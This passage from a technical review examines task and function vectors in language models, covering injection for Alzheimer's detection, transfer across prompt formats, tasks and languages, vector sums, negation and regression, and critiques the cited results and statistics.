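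A simple control would be to multiply h by a fixed factor in each layer, without extracting any vectors. Su and colleagues didn't run it, but two of their other comparisons also suggest that the vector's content matters little. When they chose the additional demonstrations in step 1 at random, accuracy on Pitt was 79.0%, almost the same as the 79.4% of the full method. When they added the whole vector at the demonstrations instead of its projection, accuracy was 77.6% on Lu and 76.4% on Pitt, compared with 77.9% and 75.9% without injection. Replacing the states lowered it to 75.7% and 72.8%. Inserting the whole vector therefore brought no clear benefit, and accuracy improved only with the projection, which removes nearly all of the vector's content.

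### How much the injection contributes

On Pitt, the full method gained 12.9 points over random demonstrations. The choice of contrasting demonstrations accounts for 9.5 of these points and the injection for 3.5. On Lu, they account for 6.9 and 3.1 points. The injection contributed more than the choice of demonstrations only on the ADReSS test set, with 8.5 points against 7.3. The injection brought no significant gain on any of the three datasets when combined with random or merely similar demonstrations.

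The ADReSS result is also the least certain. With 48 transcripts, 8.5 points is about four speakers, and the standard error of a single accuracy near 86% is about five points. Ten runs don't reduce this error, because each uses the same 48 transcripts. Su and colleagues' significance tests compare runs, so they show that the difference would probably recur on these speakers, but not whether it would recur on new ones. The gain on Pitt is smaller but corresponds to 19 of 549 transcripts, which makes it better evidence that the injection has an effect.

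However, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Delta-KNN* that ADReSS is a curated subset of Pitt, so the two datasets are not independent. Su and colleagues state that their splits don't overlap. This is essential because, if a test transcript were also in the training set, a search for the most similar demonstration would find that same transcript with its label.

On Pitt, the best run with random demonstrations made 152 errors, and the best run of the full method made 108. One type of error fell from 86 to 36, while the other rose from 66 to 72. The error analysis describes the first type as healthy speakers labelled as patients. But the full method's recall of 76.5% in its best run, with 72 cases missed, implies a class of 306 people, and the description of the data gives 306 as the number of healthy speakers. Either the two types of error or the two group sizes must have been swapped.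 This matters for a screening test because it determines whether the method finds more patients or only raises fewer false alarms.

The method also loses the main practical advantage of a task vector, because the demonstrations stay in the prompt. On a 48 GB graphics card, one run took 522 seconds, compared with 45 seconds for contrasting demonstrations alone and 16 seconds for random ones. Peak memory rose from about 16 GB to 28 GB.

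### The same task without injection

Better prompts and better demonstrations can bring similar gains. *Delta-KNN* uses the same Llama model and ADReSS test set, with a detailed prompt that lists linguistic signs of the disease and asks the model to reason about them. With this prompt, four random demonstrations gave 75.7%, more than the 70.0% that Su and colleagues obtained with eight.

Its own method selects demonstrations by their measured benefit. For every pair of training transcripts i and j, it computes

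δ(i, j) = P(correct label of j | demonstration i) − P(correct label of j | no demonstration)

For a new query, the method finds the most similar training transcripts and picks the demonstrations with the highest average δ on those transcripts. It reached 80.5% accuracy on the ADReSS test set, although the reported sensitivity and specificity imply 78.5% on a balanced set. On Canary, a harder collection of 130 speakers from a memory clinic and the community, it reached 78.5%, compared with 73.1% for random demonstrations.

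Without demonstrations, the model labelled nearly everyone in the ADReSS test set as ill. It recognised every patient but only 15% of the healthy speakers. With four random demonstrations, it recognised 58% of the healthy speakers and still identified 93% of the patients. Much of what the demonstrations supply here is the threshold for calling a speaker ill, similar to the cut-off in the string-length task. A vector that conveyed only "label this speaker as ill or healthy" would leave out that threshold.

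Label wording also matters. In *Explicit Knowledge-Guided In-Context Learning for Early Detection of Alzheimer's Disease*, Su, Miao and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy was highly sensitive to how well the label words fit the clinical context. A weak result from a task vector may therefore be partly due to poorly chosen labels.

Fine-tuning can compete with this method, even with only 108 training transcripts. Su and colleagues compared the best run of their method with several fine-tuned models. The strongest of these, which trains on artificially altered copies of the transcripts, scored 91.7% on the ADReSS test set, 83.3% on Lu and 78.0% on Pitt. Their method scored 89.6%, 83.3% and 80.3%. LoRA fine-tuning of a large language model scored only 60.4%, 64.3% and 57.9%. *What Do LLMs Know About Alzheimer's Disease?* (2026) reported new best results on Pitt from fine-tuned versions of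 BERT and T5, two older kinds of language model, and highly competitive results from a Llama model with only a billion weights.

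## Transfer to new formats, new tasks and unfamiliar data

Most of the experiments so far extract and inject a vector under nearly the same conditions, so they don't show how well it works under different ones. The new prompt may be worded differently, pose a different task, combine several tasks, or contain data unlike anything in the model's training. Papers use "out-of-distribution" for all of these cases, but success in one is little evidence of success in the others. For example, a vector for antonyms might work however the prompt is worded but be no help with synonyms.

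### New prompt formats

Todd and colleagues injected GPT-J's function vectors for six tasks into prompts that used 20 additional templates with different prefixes and separators. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations.

| Prompt | New templates, no vector | New templates, with vector | Original template, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 6.2 ± 4.3 | 40.0 ± 16.7 | 57.5 ± 1.7 |
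| Shuffled demonstrations | 32.3 ± 12.8 | 76.2 ± 13.8 | 90.8 ± 0.9 |

Accuracy was about 15 to 18 points lower than with the original template, a larger gap than their description of the results as similar suggests. The wide spread also means the vector worked much better in some cases than in others.

In five templates made of ordinary sentences, the model produced the right antonym 46 to 68% of the time with the antonym vector, compared with at most 3% without it. The vector worked even in the template "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", which calls for a synonym. This test was more lenient than the zero-shot one, because it counted an antonym anywhere in the first five generated tokens as correct.

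*Steerable but Not Decodable* repeats this test on newer models. Nadaf wrote eight templates for each of the 12 tasks, ranging from "The opposite of hot is" to "antonym(hot) =", and tested every ordered pair in all six models, 4,032 in total. In the base Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on plurals, antonyms and past tenses fell by less than 0.10 when the template changed. The largest drop, 0.176, was for translation into Spanish and came from a few templates that yielded weak vectors.

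These vectors were tested under easier conditions than GPT-J's, because every prompt already names the task. Nadaf also found that the cosine similarity between the vectors from two templates hardly predicts whether one will work in place of the other. After accounting for the task, it explains at most an additional 1.1% of the variation in accuracy.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

In all of these templates, the model has to write a word. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson varied the format more. They presented seven concepts, such as antonyms, plurals and cause-effect pairs, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice. They ran 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format, 1,050 in total, through Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B.

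They ranked the attention heads in two ways. The first ranking used the average indirect effect, as for any function vector, computed over all three formats. For the second, they measured the cosine between a head's outputs for every pair of prompts, then computed the rank correlation between these cosines and a table with 1 for pairs that share a concept and 0 for the rest. A head scores highly if, for example, its outputs are similar for all antonym prompts, whatever their format, and differ from its outputs for plural prompts. A "concept vector" is the sum of the outputs of the heads that score highest in this second ranking.

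The two top-20 lists had zero to four heads in common, depending on the model. Function vectors mostly reflected the format. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 regardless of the concept, while antonym vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice questions were nearly perpendicular.

The team compared the vectors' effects on prompts containing three examples of one concept, two English-to-French translations and a query, in that order. The models tend to continue translating, and adding the vector should make them return to the first concept. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the first token of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which token's probability rose most with each antonym vector, and by how many percentage points.

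| Vector extracted from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The token "su" is probably the start of "sucré", so the function vector from French prompts did convey the antonym task, but in French. The multiple-choice prompts ended with an opening bracket, and their vector made the model write another opening bracket.

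Concept vectors had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts, though, so they are not a better replacement for demonstrations. They can strengthen a concept that the prompt already contains but can't introduce one. Patching single heads between formats again identified function-vector heads and never concept heads.

That patching experiment also qualifies the finding about perpendicular vectors, because vectors from multiple-choice prompts still helped on open ones. Moving one head's average output from multiple-choice prompts into open English prompts raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23. Moving it from open prompts into multiple-choice ones raised it by at most 0.02. The second gain may be smaller because a multiple-choice answer requires more than the concept, since the model also has to compare the options and name a letter.

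Nadaf's small losses are compatible with the large ones here because a vector transfers much better to new wording than to a new kind of answer. It is therefore safest to extract the vector from prompts in the format where it will be used.

Function vectors can also transfer between languages. Vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the larger models towards French translations almost as strongly as vectors from French prompts did, which suggests a general signal for "foreign language". *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in three multilingual models, where vectors extracted from translating English into one language improved the rank of the correct word in other target languages. A better rank doesn't guarantee a correct translation, because the prompt or another vector still has to specify the target language. *Cross-lingual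 Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports successful transfer between languages on classification, where the model can use the same labels in every language.

### New tasks

A vector for one task rarely helps with another. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang and colleagues trained a vector on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and injected it into Llama 3.1 8B on six other tasks.

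| Task | Accuracy with the SNLI vector (%) |
|---|---|
| RTE | 46.2 |
| Capitals | 1.3 |
| Capitalisation | 0.7 |
| SST-2 | 0.0 |
| TREC | 0.0 |
| Antonyms | 0.0 |

In this experiment, SNLI and RTE both use the labels "true" and "false", and Yang and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on shared labels. A vector trained on capitals, whose answers no other task shares, did not transfer.

The RTE result is weak evidence that the vector transferred anything more than the labels. Guessing between two classes gives about 50% accuracy. RTE's validation set has 277 sentence pairs, so 46.2% is 128 correct answers, about ten fewer than expected from guessing and well within the range of chance. A vector that conveyed only "answer true or false" could therefore produce this score.

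The result is more damaging than it looks, because RTE also involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The two tasks share a rule as well as labels, so transfer should have been easiest here.

The zeros are also uninformative, because a vector that makes the model say "true" scores zero on film reviews even if it helps the model judge them. Comparing only the model's scores for the permitted labels would reveal such partial transfer. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the rules, one could train the vector on SNLI with the labels "yes" and "no" and test it on RTE, or test the existing vector on film reviews labelled "true" and "false".

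### Sums of vectors

If single vectors don't transfer to new tasks, perhaps combinations of them do. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". To build a vector for the capital of the last country, they used three simpler tasks:

v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)

The formula is exact if every function vector is the sum of one part that picks the word and another that transforms it. The parts for "first" and "copy" then cancel, leaving "last" and "capital". The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on the last item of a list.

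| Task | Ten demonstrations | Extracted vector | Sum of three vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Capitalise the first letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Capitalise | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Product to company | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

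The sum did better than the extracted vector on every task except French, and better than demonstrations on three. This makes sense for capitals, because the model often fails to infer the combined task from demonstrations. A vector extracted from those prompts therefore contains little information about the task, while the simpler tasks may yield good vectors. But on past tenses and plurals, the model gets the combined task right about nine times in ten with demonstrations, and the sum reaches only 0.29.

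Yang and colleagues added together two learned vectors, one for translating English into French and one for turning masculine nouns into feminine ones. With the sum, Llama 3.1 8B did both tasks at once (actor → actrice), much more accurately than with eight demonstrations. The comparison again favours the vectors, because training used far more labelled examples. Still, the result shows that learned vectors can be combined even though they weren't trained for this.

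Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026), in *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models*, tested sums of task vectors in three models that process images as well as text. Each task asks about one attribute of an object, such as colour or shape, or about two at once. They copied the last hidden state from a prompt for each single attribute, then added the sum of the two states to the query's hidden state. The table shows average percentage accuracy on two-attribute tasks for CLEVR (computer-generated scenes of simple objects) and GQA (photographs).

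| Model and dataset | Three demonstrations | Vector from the combined task | Sum of two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS-8B, CLEVR | 73.5 | 68.5 | 66.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, CLEVR | 68.6 | 41.8 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, CLEVR | 55.6 | 64.2 | 21.4 |
| IDEFICS-8B, GQA | 71.3 | 62.3 | 65.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, GQA | 67.7 | 61.3 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, GQA | 65.7 | 63.3 | 59.7 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that task vectors in vision-language models are additive. This holds for all three models on GQA, but only for IDEFICS on CLEVR. Adding task vectors fails on CLEVR in the other two models, including on tasks where Qwen2-VL does well with a single vector from the combined task.

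Cosine similarity did not predict this. On CLEVR, the sum was closer to the combined task's vector in LLaVA and Qwen2-VL (0.85 to 0.90) than in IDEFICS (0.74 to 0.83). Adding two whole hidden states may be part of the problem, because it counts everything they have in common twice. Todd and colleagues' formula subtracts one copy and would be easy to try here.

Even the successes are hard to interpret. In the prompts Shi and colleagues quote, the answer is "yes" or "no". If all the tasks work this way, guessing would score about 50%, so a vector that conveyed only the form of the answer would come close to some of the scores. Sums of randomly chosen attribute vectors averaged 38.6% in IDEFICS on CLEVR, which suggests that the right attributes matter. Injecting just one of the two correct vectors would be a stricter comparison.

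### Negation in unseen sentences

The mildest change in the data is a new sentence that combines words in new ways. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto used sentences from product and other reviews to test whether GPT-J and Qwen3-4B could find the negating expression, and whether they could find its scope, the part of the sentence that it negates. The negating expression was always "not", "no" or "n't". In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often".

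With a vector extracted from ten demonstrations, GPT-J found the negating expression in about 90% of new sentences and Qwen3 in about 80%. When the task was to identify the scope of the negation, accuracy with the vectors ranged from 0 to 50%, depending on the model and the form of the answer. As in Todd and colleagues' main tests, these percentages cover only sentences for which the model had answered correctly when given demonstrations.

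The high scores may not reflect an understanding of negation. With demonstrations, the models found the negating expression in 62.0% and 64.3% of all sentences, no better than a simple baseline's 64.7%. There are only three possible answers, so a vector that favoured the most common one could do well. Copied hidden states also worked best in late layers, where such a state tends to contain the answer to its own pseudo sample, and here that answer would often be right for the real query too. Sorting the results by whether the two answers match would show whether the copied state only passes on its own answer.

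The failure on scope has several possible causes. Copying out the scope takes many tokens, and the effect of one vector may not last that long. But vectors also did poorly when the model had to give only the last word of the scope. On that version, the models were right in only 24.5% and 32.6% of cases even with demonstrations, so they had probably not worked out the rule. Qwen3's results are more informative on the versions with long answers, where it was right in 69.8% and 76.0% of cases with demonstrations.

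### Regression with longer prompts

*Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (Saglam, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on prompts longer than those used in training. The models were small GPT-2 models, with 9.5 million weights, that predict the value of a function from examples. For linear functions, the training prompts had up to 41 examples and the test prompts had up to 101. Errors grow on the longer prompts, even though the functions are of a familiar kind, because the vectors that mark the later positions were never trained.

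Function vectors helped a little on linear functions, but in-context vectors made the predictions worse. Saglam and colleagues built a vector for each layer as a weighted sum of that layer's average attention head outputs, and trained the 96 weights by gradient descent. After training on prompts of 56 examples, the error stayed low on prompts of up to 101 examples. LoRA, with about 196,000 trainable parameters, brought no notable improvement.

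They conclude that their vector encodes the task and that its success is not just a form of fine-tuning. The comparison with LoRA doesn't establish this. The demonstrations remain in the prompt, so the model could still infer the function from them, and the vector may only repair what the unfamiliar positions disrupt. Injecting a vector from a different linear function would distinguish the two explanations. If the error stayed low, the vector would not be supplying the function.

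### Familiar tasks and unfamiliar ones

Transfer is harder when the task was absent from the model's training. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong studied this case in small transformers, because nobody can be sure which tasks are new to a pretrained language model. Besides the dice with a hidden bias, they used linear functions and Markov chains, in which the probabilities of the next token depend only on the current one. The models for dice and Markov chains have six layers and 128-dimensional hidden states, and the model for linear functions has 16 layers.

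They define the task vector θₖ as the average hidden state on long sequences from task k, minus the average over all tasks. When the sequence is still short and the task uncertain, the hidden state should be

h ≈ μ + Σₖ βₖθₖ + ν

where μ is the average state, ν depends on the current token, and βₖ is the probability of task k given the sequence so far. For example, suppose the model knows two equally common dice, one of which rolls a six half the time and the other one time in six. After a single six, the probability of the first die is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4, so the state should contain ¾θ₁ + ¼θ₂. The measured weights followed these probabilities for linear functions and Markov chains as well as for dice, and the formula fitted well except early in the sequence and in the last layers of some models.

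A mixture of familiar dice can't represent every new one. The probabilities of a six-sided die have five degrees of freedom, since they add up to one, while mixtures of three task vectors all lie in a plane. Yan and colleagues prove a theorem about this, which rests on four assumptions:

- After a long enough sequence, the hidden state depends only on the task and the current token.
- The model's predictions for new tasks are within δ of the true probabilities.
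- Predictions change by at most L times the change in the hidden state.
- The hidden states stay within a bounded region.

Then some hidden states for new tasks must lie at least roughly this far from the space of task vectors:

(a − δ)/L − C/(2^(d/k) − 1)

Here d is the number of degrees of freedom of the predictions, k is the dimension of the space, and a and C are positive constants. The reasoning is that a low-dimensional space is too small to keep many different tasks apart. With d = 5 and k = 2, the last term is about C/4.7. The theorem gives no values for a and C, so for three dice the bound could be negative and therefore uninformative. The bound is informative only when d is much larger than k, and it never implies that the new states are perpendicular to the familiar ones.

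Experiments by Yan and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained models on sequences of which 90% came from three main tasks and the rest from up to 1,024 minor ones. They then removed parts of the hidden state and measured how much worse the models performed. In the table, 100% means the model lost everything it had gained from reading the context, and higher values mean it did even worse.

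| Model | Task-vector space removed: main tasks | Task-vector space removed: new tasks | Other subspace removed: main tasks | Other subspace removed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear functions | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

The team found the "other subspace", a set of directions perpendicular to the task vectors, by optimisation on minor tasks. Removing the same number of random directions had an effect of only 2 to 3%. So in these models, familiar and new tasks depend on different parts of the hidden state.

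A model apparently develops the second, general method when it sees too little of each task to memorise it. When Yan and colleagues kept the amount of data per minor task constant, adding more tasks no longer caused the switch to this method, at least over the range they could test. Making the model wider only delayed the switch.

Therefore, no mixture of stored task vectors can be expected to handle a new task, but a hidden state copied from a prompt about that task might, because it contains both parts.

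The definition of a task vector doesn't apply when a sequence can't be summarised briefly. In a fourth experiment, the hidden task was a string of balanced brackets scattered among random tokens. The hidden state never came to depend only on the task and a few recent tokens, and at some positions these explained almost none of its variation. Because the model tracked the whole bracket string so far, there was no fixed task vector.

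Yan and colleagues also studied 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They used word tasks from Todd and colleagues as familiar tasks, and made unfamiliar ones by applying an unnatural change to the input or the answer. With more demonstrations, hidden states for a familiar task moved towards its task vector, while those for unfamiliar tasks stayed nearly perpendicular to the plane of the three familiar task vectors. But a fourth familiar task, such as naming capitals, might also lie outside that plane. The removal experiment on the small models therefore needs to be repeated on the pretrained ones, with other familiar tasks as a control.
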